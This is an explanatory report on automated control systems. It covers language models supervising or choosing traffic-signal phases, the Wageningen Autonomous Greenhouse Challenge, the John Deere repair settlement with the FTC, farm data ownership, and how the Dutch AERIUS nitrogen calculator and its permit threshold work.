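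The full system beat the ordinary controller every time, often by a wide margin. With the short prompt, adding a language model made results worse in six of the twelve comparisons. In the worst case, the share of elderly people who got across in time fell from 30 to 4 per cent, which would be dangerous on a real street. The choice of model also had effects that would be hard to predict. Under max-pressure control in heavy traffic, DeepSeek-V3 nearly eliminated the ambulances' delay on its first attempt, while GPT-4o cut it by only about a quarter. GPT-4o did better with the pedestrians, however. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might cope better with a short prompt.

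The system did better on its second attempt, but that attempt dealt with the same incident as the first. The improvement shows that the memory works, but it doesn't show that the system would do well on a different event.

Gains were smaller for crashes and roadworks. In heavy traffic, the full system cut the average delay after a crash from 306 to 232 seconds under max-pressure and from 216 to 185 under predictive control. With roadworks, the reduction was 4 to 10 per cent. Once the two language models had past cases to copy, their results were identical, presumably because both wrote the same settings. An engineer could probably have matched those results with a single rule that gives every blocked lane a weight of zero, but the study did not test such a rule.

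In the pedestrian test, Wei and colleagues counted completed crossings but did not report how long drivers waited, so a signal that always gave pedestrians the longest possible green might have scored just as well. In every test, the software was given a correct description of the incident. On a street, someone would have to build a system to provide that description from cameras or drivers' phones.

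### Choosing the phase, supervising, or training

Researchers have given language models three roles at junctions, one of which is supervising a narrow controller, as in *Virtual Traffic Police*. *DGLight* (Yu, 2026) describes a different kind of supervision in iLLM-TSC, where a learned controller proposes each action and a language model approves or changes it when sensor data are poor or something rare happens. Yu objects that such hybrids inherit the weaknesses of the underlying controller.

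In the most ambitious role, the language model chooses the signal phase itself. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved the right action, then trained it further in a simulator. The model reads the queues, messages from neighbouring junctions and any incident report as text, writes out its reasoning and names one of four phases.

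Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 on 200 short incident descriptions they wrote based on traffic authorities' records, with the managers' own responses as the correct answers. Traffic-R1 got 85 per cent right. Two much larger general models with no special training in traffic got 88 and 93 per cent. In a separate simulation where 5 per cent of vehicles were emergency vehicles, Traffic-R1 had the best result, and these vehicles' trips took 25 per cent less time than under max-pressure. But max-pressure had no way of recognising emergency vehicles, so the comparison mostly shows the value of being able to identify them.

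In ordinary traffic, language models have only a small advantage. In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the published Traffic-R1 model on five sets of traffic data from two Chinese cities and found average trips 1 to 4 per cent shorter than under max-pressure. Their own language model, trained by scoring each step of its reasoning, made trips 5 to 8 per cent shorter. But AdvancedCoLight, a narrow controller trained by reinforcement learning, beat Traffic-R1 on all five sets and came within about 4 per cent of that model. In Zou and colleagues' tests, AdvancedCoLight had done worse than even max-pressure on all five. Both teams trained it on artificial traffic and tested it on data it had not been trained on, so the ranking seems to depend heavily on who sets up the test.

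In Yu's DGLight, the language model also chooses the phase, but it is trained on scores that a narrow controller gives each possible phase. Yu describes the result as competitive with strong narrow controllers. *OracleTSC* reports that earlier attempts to train language models for signals by this kind of reinforcement were unstable and added little to the models' original ability.

In the third role, the language model is used only to help train a narrow controller. *LATS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written description of each junction into a list of numbers. A much smaller network learns to reproduce those numbers, so the trained controller can run without the language model. In simulations, average trips were shorter than under the best competing controller, by about 9 per cent on a grid network and about 12 per cent on one based on Monaco. This is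 a good way to get some of a general model's knowledge into a small, fast program. It does not solve the ambulance problem, though, because the trained controller still receives only the junction's layout, the state of the lights, and counts of moving and stopped vehicles.

### Traffic-R1 outside the simulator

All the results so far come from simulations or written test questions. Zou and colleagues also claim in their summary that the model manages real signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. But in the appendix they describe a system covering ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, and write that direct model control was not feasible because of regulations and safety rules.

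For routine traffic, a narrow forecasting model predicts the next day's flows from 30 days of records. Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority review it before anyone uses it. Traffic-R1 changes signals live only during incidents, under supervision. It works mostly like an assistant to engineers, which *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim et al., 2025) identifies as the earliest role proposed for language models in signal control.

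Over six weeks, the city alternated weekly between this arrangement and manual control. During weekday evening peaks, average queues were 9 per cent shorter with Traffic-R1 and the longest queues were 4 per cent shorter. Staff time fell from more than two hours a day to a little over half an hour. These gains are useful, but three weeks under each system is short, and manual control is a weaker comparison than a modern adaptive system. Zou and colleagues also give no separate results for how the system handled incidents live, which is the use this section is concerned with.

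Three of the seven authors list an affiliation with PCITECH, a technology company. The city is unnamed, so outsiders can hardly check the figures. Zou and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of a major computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but reviewers would have had the same difficulty. The deployment is probably real, though it is a supervised pilot in which the language model does not run a city's lights on its own.

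### Transmitters, detectors and control rooms

Ambulances are more predictable than most unexpected events, and many cities already have a narrow system for handling them. A transmitter in the ambulance signals a receiver at the junction, and the controller then ends the green lights for conflicting traffic and gives the ambulance's approach a green. The controller follows a fixed rule, so it does not have to interpret a description of the event.

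Narrow algorithms can also help slow pedestrians. Britain's Puffin crossings use detectors to hold traffic at red while someone is still crossing, up to a set limit. This is more direct than the language model's method in *Virtual Traffic Police*, which can make a longer green more likely but does not check whether the person has reached the kerb.

These devices handle only the events their designers planned for. An ambulance transmitter does not help with a crash, and it needs equipment in every vehicle and at every junction. For crashes, AlphaGalileo's *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption* describes a controller trained to reduce the total harm from a disruption. It has worked only in simulation and would need local incident data and human oversight before being used on streets.

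For other unexpected events, an operator in a city control room can look at a camera, change the signal timings, and send a police officer or a tow truck. Operators at Boston's traffic centre already adjust signals live. Wei and colleagues call manual intervention slow and labour-intensive, which is plausible, but they did not measure how long it takes or include a human operator in their tests. An operator also has more options than a model that must pick one of four signal phases, none of which stops traffic in every direction.

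### Response time, cost and new errors

Zhang and colleagues measured about 6.5 seconds per decision when a language model controlled the signals directly, compared with less than a ten-thousandth of a second for LATS. In their simulation, a decision is due every 10 seconds, so the language model would take most of that time. An ambulance at 50 kilometres an hour covers 90 metres in 6.5 seconds. Traffic-R1 is faster, averaging under 2 seconds on a single graphics processor. *CoLLMLight* avoids the wait by running the reasoning separately from the signal decisions. In *Virtual Traffic Police*, the ordinary controller handles the frequent decisions, so the language model has more time to process the incident.

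Costs are harder to compare, because neither Wei and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues give a price per junction. A supervisor can use the signal equipment a city already has, which should make it much cheaper than a full replacement. Sensors may well cost more than the model. Traffic-R1 relies on roadside cameras and radar, and other software must turn their output into text. When a language model is used only in training, the extra computing is done in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues needed about 24 hours for every 1,000 practice runs, compared with 4 hours for ordinary learned controllers.

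Language models also make errors that simpler equipment does not. A broken transmitter leaves the ambulance in the queue, but a language model can misread the situation and give a green to the blocked road. In one roadworks test, a model gave a closed lane a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 instead of zero. A false report from a driver's phone could have a similar effect even if the model was working perfectly. The model's written reasoning helps engineers find mistakes, but it can be misleading, since a model may reach the right phase from false statements about the traffic. Zhao and colleagues designed their training to penalise this. How often such errors would occur across a city is unknown, and Zou and colleagues say that their deployment was too small to tell.

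### Useful, but not yet shown to be necessary

The simulations are fairly good evidence that a language model, given an accurate description of an event and clear instructions, can improve on a controller that has no information about the event. They don't show that junctions need a language model, because narrow equipment could have given those controllers the information they lacked. Such equipment already exists for ambulances and slow pedestrians, and a city without it should probably buy it first.

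Language models are more plausibly needed for events that nobody listed in advance, such as a sinkhole or a loose horse. Human operators handle these now, so a language model would have to do better than they do, or well enough to save a useful amount of staff time. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar incidents to an operator, a language model, and an operator using a language model, and would measure the delay to everyone at the junction, including pedestrians.

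## Greenhouses run by algorithms and tractors locked by software

A greenhouse suits automatic control better than a road junction, where drivers change their routes when traffic improves. Glass keeps out most of the weather, and a computer already operates the heating, lamps and vents. The grower's skill lies in choosing the computer's settings, such as the air temperature and when to water. Since 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has run the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition to test whether software can choose these settings as well as people do.

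In each round, teams control identical 96-square-metre compartments over the internet. Their algorithms send settings for heat, ventilation, screens, lamps, carbon dioxide and, in most rounds, water to a standard greenhouse computer, which operates the equipment. Another compartment serves as a reference, run by Dutch growers in the first two rounds and by the organisers' own algorithm in 2024.

| Round | Crop | Best team's net profit | Reference's net profit | Teams ahead of the reference |
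|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 per m² | 1 of 5 |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | €6.86 per m² | €3.10 per m² | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | €5.93 per m² | €4.64 per m² | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | €0.34 per m² per day | €0.13 per m² per day | 2 of 5, and one level |

The organisers changed the prices and the list of costs between rounds, so each profit can be compared only with the other figure in its row.

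### Four rounds of the challenge

The cucumber round lasted about four months. Net profit made up half of each team's score, a jury's opinion of the algorithm 30 per cent, and the use of energy, water, carbon dioxide and pesticide 20 per cent (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019, *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*). The winning team, Sonoma, made 17 per cent more profit than the growers. Its harvest of first-class fruit was 6 per cent larger (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020, *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*).

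Sonoma won mainly by using its lamps heavily. The growers had started with little artificial light because they believed this would prepare the plants for autumn. In the organisers' simulations, the growers would have earned more with Sonoma's lighting. Hemming and colleagues say any grower can apply this lesson without AI. Sonoma's software also relied on rules written by people, because the season was too short for continuous learning. Another team, deep_greens, had connection problems, and its plants got very little water for several days. It made a profit of €7.38 per square metre, about a third of what the growers made.

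Workers still pruned, picked and measured the cucumbers by hand. The teams sent the workers pruning instructions every week, and most of the instructions for leaves came from experts' rules rather than the algorithms.

Cherry tomatoes were a harder test, because their price depended on sugar content and season as well as weight. All five teams made more profit than the growers, even though the growers' compartment was among the three most productive. Yields ranged from 12.9 to 14.4 kilograms per square metre. The growers lost because of their costs, using 33 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with 12.9 for the winning team, Automatoes. Near the end they also increased the number of stems to 8 per square metre, which raised the harvest but cost more in labour than it brought in.

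The published accounts for this round are inconsistent. Income minus costs gives €11.15 for Automatoes and €6.18 for the growers, not the stated €6.86 and €3.10. The growers come last either way, but on the stated figures the weakest team beat them by only 9 cents. People also helped the software, since Hemming and colleagues write that every team kept humans involved in decisions.

In the lettuce round, the organisers charged teams €1 for each manual intervention. A head of at least 250 grams earned 50 cents, a slightly lighter one 40 cents, and a small or deformed one nothing. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning team, Koala, used no lamps in the early-summer crop that counted. It earned €14.16 per square metre before costs, compared with €12.12 in the reference compartment. The other four teams made less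 profit than the reference, and one of them made a loss. All five harvested too late, Koala by eight days. Greenhouse staff decided the watering and nutrients, so the algorithms had less to do than in other rounds.

The 2024 round came closest to real autonomy. Teams lost access to their software on 15 September, and the algorithms managed the dwarf tomatoes until the harvests in November. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of the winning team, IDEAS, mainly to close spacing, which averaged 39.7 pots per square metre, compared with 25.3 in the reference. The team's yield was equivalent to 45 kilograms per square metre a year, against 35 for the reference and about 30 for ordinary commercial cherry tomatoes. The annual figure assumes that the autumn yield would hold all year, and the commercial crop grows on tall vines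 in a different system.

The choice of target also helped IDEAS. Shops sell dwarf tomatoes as ornamental plants, but the organisers had no objective measure of beauty, so they paid for ripe fruit instead. Dense planting produced thin stems and unstable plants, and lower leaves turned yellow in several compartments. The profit formula penalised neither problem, so the algorithm was not optimised to avoid them.

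Another team, Trigger, based its watering on the weight of pots on a scale. Staff spaced the plants out as they grew, which changed the number of pots on the scale. As with the thermostat that has a lamp under its sensor, the reading no longer meant what the designers had assumed, and watering stopped completely until people intervened. A third team, Tomatonuts, manually moved its harvest earlier because it feared whitefly damage, and its algorithm received no data on pests.

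Staff also moved the pots, picked the fruit, looked for insects and repaired equipment. In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), project leader Silke Hemming says that no commercial grower has fully automated a growing cycle, although some already let software control the temperature. The university has announced a fifth round for 2026.

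Each strategy ran in only one compartment per round, so a small lead could easily be luck. The larger leads are good evidence that narrow systems can choose greenhouse settings about as well as skilled growers, and sometimes better. They are weaker evidence that the algorithms are sophisticated, because several of the biggest gains came from one bold choice, such as brighter lamps or closer planting, that a person could copy.

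### How a crop model chooses the light

The teams used many methods, but one of the clearest is the predictive control that also appears in traffic signals. Hemming and colleagues describe earlier Dutch experiments with tomatoes and sweet peppers in which a computer repeated the following cycle every day:

1. A crop model forecasts growth. It calculates how much sugar the leaves will make from the expected light, temperature and carbon dioxide, subtracts what the plant needs to maintain itself, and divides the rest among roots, stems, leaves and fruit.
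2. An optimiser runs the model with many possible settings and compares the profits.
3. The greenhouse computer applies the best settings, but only until the next calculation.
4. Sensors and workers measure what happened, and the software corrects its forecast before starting again.

In its simplest form, the optimiser looks for the settings that maximise

profit = *p* × *Y* − *c*ₑ × *E* − *c*ₕ × *H* − *c*ₓ × *C*

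where *Y* is the expected yield and *p* its price. *E*, *H* and *C* are the electricity, heat and carbon dioxide that the settings require, and each *c* is the price of one unit. A common way to make the correction in step 4 is

new estimate = forecast + *g* × (measurement − forecast)

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far the engineers trust the measurement. If the model predicts 500 fruits per square metre, a worker counts 460, and *g* is 0.5, the new estimate is 480.

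A change in the electricity price alters the best light level even if nothing changes in the greenhouse. The lamps in the 2024 round supplied up to 200 micromoles of light per square metre per second and produced 3.2 micromoles per joule of electricity. Raising the light level by 50 micromoles per square metre per second for ten hours takes about 0.156 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The example in this table is based on the assumptions that tomatoes sell for €3 a kilogram and that each increase in light adds less fruit than the one before. The fruit weights are invented.

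| Increase in light (micromoles) | Extra fruit | Value of fruit | Cost at €0.20 per kWh | Cost at €0.30 per kWh | Cost at €0.40 per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 20 g | 6.0 cents | 3.1 cents | 4.7 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 50 to 100 | 17 g | 5.1 cents | 3.1 cents | 4.7 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 100 to 150 | 13 g | 3.9 cents | 3.1 cents | 4.7 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 150 to 200 | 8 g | 2.4 cents | 3.1 cents | 4.7 cents | 6.3 cents |

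At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the first three increases pay for themselves, so the optimiser sets the lamps to 150 micromoles. At 30 cents, the third increase costs more than the fruit it adds is worth, and the best level falls to 100. At 40 cents, the lamps stay off. A real optimiser would also count the heat from the lamps, which reduces the heating bill.

The organisers charged 4 cents off-peak and 8 cents on-peak for electricity in the cherry tomato round, but 20 and 30 cents in 2024. A fixed rule such as "use plenty of light" could do well at the old prices and lose money at the new ones, whereas an optimiser only has to be given the new price.

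The best level of lamplight also depends on the plant's age and the time of year. In simulations by Hemming and colleagues, two more hours of lamplight a day for one week added about 10 cents per square metre to profit in February or March. The same light lowered profit just after planting, when the plants were too small to use the extra sugar they made, and again in late spring, when sunlight was plentiful and tomatoes were cheap. With the best lighting every week, Automatoes would have earned another €1.40 per square metre.

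Automatoes divided the work into three levels. One set the long-term plan for stems and pruning, another set the climate for the next 24 hours, and the third adjusted the equipment. Its short-term forecasts came from recorded data rather than equations describing the greenhouse. Teams that do use a crop model choose it partly for practical reasons. Fink, Martínez Velásquez and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Dynamic Tomato Growth Models for Optimal Control in Greenhouses*, found that three established models predicted similar yields, but only two currently worked with an optimiser.

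### Commercial greenhouses

Some of this work has reached commercial growers. The start-up Koidra was part of the winning lettuce team, whose captain had also led Sonoma, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads 'Team Koala' to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*. Holmes (2026), in *Can computers grow better crops?*, reports that more than 50 growers in 13 countries use a platform from Hexafarms, a Berlin company that combines sensors with machine learning. Adoption on this scale suggests that growers find the product useful, but it doesn't show how much more they earn.

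*iGrow* (2021) reports that, in a tomato pilot, its controller raised yield by 10 per cent and net profit by 93 per cent compared with planting experts. Profit could rise this much more than yield if margins were thin. A greenhouse that takes in €100 and spends €89 makes €11, and a crop 10 per cent larger at the same cost would raise this to €21. A grower with wider margins would see a much smaller percentage gain in profit. The controller's developers reported the result themselves.

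### Open fields

A farmer cannot control the light over a wheat field or keep hail off it. Farmers mostly control water, fertiliser, pesticide and the timing of work, and a mistake in any of them may not show for weeks. Fields are also harder to measure. Each 96-square-metre greenhouse compartment at Wageningen had its own box of climate sensors. A 50-hectare field would need about 5,200 boxes for the same coverage, so farmers rely on a few probes, satellite images and their own inspections. Pests are a problem even in greenhouses, and an open field has no netting to keep insects out. The simulation models used in the first two rounds left out pests and diseases.

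Automated irrigation is the easiest of these jobs to turn into a control loop. A probe measures soil moisture, and a controller opens a valve when the soil gets too dry. If a crop uses 5 millimetres of water a day and the farmer irrigates once the soil has lost 40, the valve opens every eight days in dry weather. If 20 millimetres of rain is forecast for the ninth day, the controller could save half the water by waiting, but the crop will suffer if the rain misses the farm. A probe in a wet hollow would also leave the rest of the field too dry.

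The Wageningen trials, in which a university rather than a seller did the measuring, give some evidence on watering. In the cherry tomato round, four of the five teams used less water per kilogram than the growers, including Automatoes, which used 9 per cent less. In the cucumber round, Sonoma used 11 per cent less, but the other four teams used more, one of them 38 per cent more, so automation doesn't guarantee a saving. The figures also reflect each team's whole strategy, because a bigger harvest lowers the water used per kilogram even if the watering stays the same. The results may not carry over to fields, where rain and uneven soil make watering harder to manage.

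Camera-guided spraying is meant to put herbicide only on weeds. Cameras along the sprayer's boom photograph the ground, a trained model separates weeds from crop, and the controller opens the nozzle above each weed. At 20 kilometres an hour, a delay of a tenth of a second moves the spray by 56 centimetres. The method saves less herbicide on weedier fields. If a third of the ground has weeds, even a perfect sprayer must treat that third, and on a field full of weeds it saves almost nothing. A fair trial would spray neighbouring strips with and without camera guidance and compare the surviving weeds and the harvest as well as the herbicide used, because a system can save herbicide by missing weeds.

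Petropoulou and colleagues trained a model on just 23 labelled images from greenhouse cameras, and it separated lettuce from the background almost perfectly. But once the leaves overlapped, it was almost impossible to tell which leaf belonged to which plant. Telling a young weed from a young crop plant in dust and changing light is harder, and a mistake can kill the crop or let the weed set seed.

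### Who may repair a John Deere tractor

The much simpler software in farm machines has caused a bigger dispute over who holds power. When a sensor fails on a modern tractor, the onboard computer records a fault and may limit or stop the engine. A farmer can often replace the part with ordinary tools, but the tractor may not run properly until someone connects diagnostic software, which can identify the fault, reprogram the electronics and restart the machine.

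John Deere makes the only software that can carry out every electronic repair on its equipment, as Power Progress' *Deere, FTC settle farmer's right to repair dispute* (2026) explains. It used to give this software only to authorised dealers, so a farmer whose combine stopped during harvest might have had to wait for a dealer while the crop stood in the field, even if there was a good mechanic nearby.

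On 15 January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued Deere. Arizona, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin joined the case. The FTC alleged that Deere had illegally monopolised repairs, causing delays and higher prices for farmers while increasing its own profits. According to Mondaq's *Right To Repair Alert*, Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the suit and objected to its timing just before a change of president. He later became chairman and welcomed the settlement.

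The court refused Deere's request to dismiss the case. The two sides then exchanged evidence for a year before announcing a settlement on 8 July 2026, in which Deere neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. In its statement to Power Progress, the company describes the agreement as formalizing a commitment it already had, and says its aim has always been to keep customers' machines running. It also wants to preserve its ability to support equipment safety. Safety is a reasonable ground for restricting some changes to engine software, but it hardly justifies preventing an independent mechanic from diagnosing a fault.

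Under its settlement with the FTC and states, Deere must for ten years offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair tools and manuals that its dealers have, on fair and reasonable terms. It must also report regularly on its compliance. New tools are covered only once about half the dealers have them, so dealers may keep a head start on the newest repairs. Stempel (2026), in *Deere settles lawsuit by FTC, states over equipment repair restrictions*, adds that Deere will pay $1 million towards the states' legal costs, and that it agreed in April 2026 to pay $99 million to settle a related class action. The FTC settlement still needed approval from a federal judge, Iain Johnston, when the parties announced it.

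State law may offer a more lasting remedy, because the settlement covers one company and expires after ten years. The FTC supported right-to-repair legislation in the California and Colorado legislatures in 2023 and 2024, according to Mondaq.

The dispute is direct evidence that narrow systems can shift power. A program that checks engine faults has a very narrow task. Farmers kept the tractor, the land and the right to decide what to plant, but they lost some of their practical ability to get a stopped machine working again. The federal government and five states litigated for a year and a half before winning a promise to restore that ability.

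### Who controls farm data

Control of data can also shift power, though less visibly. Greenhouse platforms collect readings on climate, growth and pests, and many tractors send records of their work to the manufacturer. Most countries don't treat data as property in quite the way they treat land, so the grower's contract with the company largely decides who may copy, sell or delete it. A clause giving the grower ownership of the readings is useful, but it may not cover a model the company has already trained on them.

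The data is valuable mostly because it combines records from many farms. Holmes reports that Hexafarms claims to have more crop data than major seed breeders. If this is true, the company may know things about a crop that no single customer can check. Growers benefit when the model learns from other growers' mistakes, and a small grower could never collect as much data alone. But unless the contract forbids sharing the records, a buyer could use them to see which farms could accept a lower price, and a landlord could see which could pay a higher rent.

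Wageningen has been more open, publishing the data from all four rounds so that anyone can use them to build a competing controller. The teams did not have to publish their code. This seems sensible, because a company can still profit from a better algorithm without being the only one that holds the data.

The four questions about power have different answers for the grower, the machine's manufacturer and the data platform:

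| Question | Grower | Manufacturer | Data platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | Chooses the crop, and whether to favour profit, quality or low energy use | Decides when the software limits or stops the engine | Builds the model that ranks one setting above another |
| Who can override? | Can change greenhouse settings, but needs the right software for some tractor repairs | Controls the repair software, within the law and any court order | Can change or end the service, within its contract |
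| Who sees the data? | Sees the farm's own readings | Sees fault records and other data that the machine sends | Sees readings from many farms |
| Who must obey? | Has to wait when a machine will not run | Must share its tools under the settlement, if the judge approves it | Must follow its contracts and data law |

The greenhouse grower is in the better position for now, since anyone who distrusts the software can go back to setting the temperature by hand, as long as somebody still knows how to grow the crop. Hemming and colleagues give the shortage of skilled growers as a main reason for automating greenhouses, and the shortage could get worse if beginners never have to choose the settings themselves. A large grower could keep one compartment under manual control, which would preserve the skill and provide a fair comparison for testing the platform's claims.

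## The Dutch nitrogen calculator that decides farm permits

A Dutch farmer who wants to build a barn cannot avoid AERIUS Calculator, the program that Dutch law prescribes for estimating how much nitrogen a new activity will add to protected nature. A greenhouse grower, by contrast, can return to manual control. AERIUS is an ordinary scientific model made of equations, weather statistics and emissions tables. It has no general intelligence and operates no equipment. If its estimate is above a very low limit, the farmer needs a permit that some provinces have almost stopped issuing.

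### From a barn to a hectare of heath

Manure and urine release ammonia, engines and furnaces release nitrogen oxides, and the wind carries both away. Some of the nitrogen settles directly on soil and leaves (dry deposition), and some is washed out of the air by rain (wet deposition). According to the official handbook, AERIUS (2024), ammonia generally lands closer to its source than nitrogen oxides do, and a forest catches more nitrogen than an open field. Nitrogen is a fertiliser, so a little helps every plant. Larger amounts let a few species crowd out the rest, and still larger amounts acidify the soil.

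To run a calculation, the user draws the barn on a map and enters the number of animals and the type of housing. AERIUS multiplies the number of animals by an emission factor. If the housing emits 10 kilograms of ammonia per cow per year, a hundred cows emit 1,000 kilograms. The height and heat of the exhaust matter too, because a warm plume rises and thins out before it reaches the ground. For a road, the user enters traffic numbers, speed and congestion.

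A dispersion model then estimates where the emissions go. For barns, AERIUS uses OPS, a model maintained by the RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment. Near the source, OPS treats the emissions as a plume whose concentration falls off on either side like a bell curve. In the textbook version, the concentration at ground level directly downwind is

*C* = *Q* / (π × *u* × *a* × *b*) × exp(−*h*² / 2*b*²)

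where *Q* is the emission rate, *u* the wind speed and *h* the height of the plume. The plume's sideways spread *a* and vertical spread *b* both grow with distance, so the concentration drops. OPS repeats the calculation for different types of weather and weights each result by how often that weather occurs, which gives a yearly average. It also allows for chemical changes and for nitrogen lost on the way. For moving traffic, a separate road model covers the first 5 kilometres.

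Dry deposition is the concentration multiplied by a deposition velocity, which depends on the vegetation. Suppose a barn raises the ammonia concentration over a heath by 0.01 micrograms per cubic metre, and the deposition velocity is 1 centimetre per second. Over a year, about 32 grams of ammonia settle on each hectare. AERIUS expresses this in moles of nitrogen, a mole being a unit chemists use to count atoms or molecules. The ammonia contains about 26 grams of nitrogen, which is about 1.9 moles at 14 grams per mole.

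AERIUS reports results for hexagons of one hectare, normally using the value at the centre for the whole hexagon. When a source lies within 300 metres of the centre, the program instead averages over many points inside the hexagon. Cells of 10 by 10 metres would have suited ecologists better, but the designers judged that the underlying models could not support that much detail.

AERIUS's *Projectberekening* (2025) calculates the nitrogen deposition from a site in the village of Rekken that would emit 298.6 kilograms of ammonia and 194.7 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a year. The site would add at most 1.05 moles of nitrogen, or about 15 grams, to any hectare each year. Total deposition in the Netherlands ranges from 1,000 to 4,000 moles per hectare, according to slides by the consultant Brouwer, so the site would increase it by about a thousandth at most.

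### Two barns on either side of the limit

European and Dutch law give the number its legal force. The EU's Habitats Directive allows authorities to approve a project only if they can exclude significant harm to a Natura 2000 area, part of a European network of protected nature. Advice from the Council of State, Raad van State (2025), describes two stages. The first is a screening to determine whether harm is possible. If it is, the applicant needs a permit and a full assessment that leaves no reasonable scientific doubt. Dutch regulations require AERIUS for the nitrogen calculation, and an amendment in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2025), specifies the 2025 version.

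AERIUS rounds to hundredths of a mole, so it treats any amount of nitrogen under 0.005 moles per hectare per year as zero (Backes and Petersen, 2026, *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid*). That is 0.07 grams of nitrogen a year on an area somewhat larger than a football pitch.

Two hypothetical barns stand near the same overloaded heath. Barn A's highest contribution is 0.0049 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year and Barn B's is 0.0051, a difference of less than 3 milligrams. Barn A's figure rounds to 0.00, so the province has no nitrogen-related reason to require a nature permit, and the farmer can go ahead once any other permissions are in place. Barn B's figure rounds to 0.01, so the screening cannot rule out harm and the farmer has to apply for a permit with a full assessment.

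Barn B's farmer can try to offset the new emissions by closing an old barn. Gemeente.nu's *Ook bij bestemmingsplannen verandert de aanpak van intern salderen* lists the conditions that the highest administrative court applies to zoning plans: the old emissions must really end, the law must guarantee that they do, and nature recovery must not already depend on the same reduction. A plan for 1,000 homes in Rijswijk met these conditions.

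Few barns come as close to the limit as these two. Computed deposition rises roughly in proportion to emissions, so the Rekken site would reach the limit with about 0.9 kilograms of nitrogen oxides and 1.4 kilograms of ammonia a year, which is less ammonia than one dairy cow emits. A farm far enough from protected nature can stay below the limit, but in much of the country almost any new barn exceeds it.

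The legal meaning of a result can also change while the model stays the same. The handbook gives the example of a business that already contributes 0.004 moles and wants to raise that to 0.006. The increase of 0.002 is below the limit. But in December 2024 the court ruled that a screening may no longer subtract what the site already emits, so the full 0.006 now counts and the business needs a permit.

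The province of Brabant had 1,713 permit applications pending in September 2026, 95 per cent of them from farmers, compared with 365 in 2023, according to Omroep Brabant's *Brabant al drieënhalf jaar op stikstofslot en einde is nog niet* (2026). The province dealt with only 69 in 2025. AERIUS is not the only cause of the backlog. Brabant stopped issuing permits because its protected areas were in such poor condition that courts would probably overturn new ones, and a more accurate calculator would not improve the condition of those areas.

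### The 2019 ruling and the protests

AERIUS began in 2015 as the calculator for the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), a permit scheme meant to combine economic growth with nature protection. The scheme did not require permits for activities that contributed little nitrogen, so many small farms only had to notify the authorities.

On 29 May 2019 the Council of State, a division of which is the highest administrative court, ruled against the scheme. The ruling followed a 2018 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Both courts held that a government may exempt small contributions only if it has first assessed the combined deposition of all the exempt projects. Farmers who had followed the rules and sent in their notifications now had no valid permission.

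Large tractor protests followed that autumn. The anger has lasted, and Omroep Brabant describes fierce protests and veiled threats over the province's own nitrogen measures. BBB, a farmers' party, was the big winner in Brabant in 2023 but stayed out of the governing coalition because it would not accept nitrogen measures that affected farming.

The ruling also explains why the calculation limit is so low. The Council's advisers write that the limit reflects the available computing power and is deliberately as low as possible so that permits do not add nitrogen to overloaded areas.

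A second limit is that AERIUS does not count a project's deposition more than 25 kilometres from the source. According to ministerial answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the cabinet introduced this cut-off in July 2021, after research supported it on technical grounds. The court accepted it in April 2023, in a case about a motorway extension. Nitrogen travels further than this, and the RIVM applies no cut-off when it calculates national totals. The cut-off can also produce false increases. If a farmer moves a barn slightly and a new hexagon comes within range, AERIUS may report extra deposition there although almost nothing has changed.

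### The proposal to raise the limit

Many politicians now want a similar cut-off for small amounts. Their main scientific support comes from Arthur Petersen, a professor at University College London. In *Position paper rekenkundige ondergrens bij project-specifieke berekeningen van stikstofdeposities* (2024), he argues that nobody can show a causal link between a source and its deposition when the computed amount is too far below what instruments could measure. In a January 2025 opinion for the agriculture minister, he put the limit at about 1 mole, 200 times the present one. Germany uses 21 moles, according to *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofberekeningen* (2026) by the Landsadvocaat, the government's law firm.

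| Highest contribution, in moles per hectare per year | Present limit of 0.005 | Proposed limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Barn A, 0.0049 | No permit needed for nitrogen | No permit needed for nitrogen |
| Barn B, 0.0051 | Permit and full assessment | No permit needed for nitrogen |
| A larger barn, 0.7 | Permit and full assessment | Depends on the rounding |
| The Rekken site, 1.05 | Permit and full assessment | Permit and full assessment |

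It is unclear what would happen to the larger barn because the proposals differ. The Landsadvocaat says results below 1 mole are too unreliable to use. In June, six members of parliament proposed a motion for a limit of at least 0.5 mole, which becomes 1 after rounding (*Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s*, 2026).

In May 2025, the Council of State's advisers doubted that the higher limit would survive in court. They wrote that an amount of nitrogen too small for instruments to detect may still be there, and that a model can still estimate it reasonably well. They considered any such limit defensible only after the government had carried out a strong programme of nature recovery. In *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (2025), the EIB, a research institute for the building industry, calls the Council's reasoning inconsistent and says it leaves out essential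 points.

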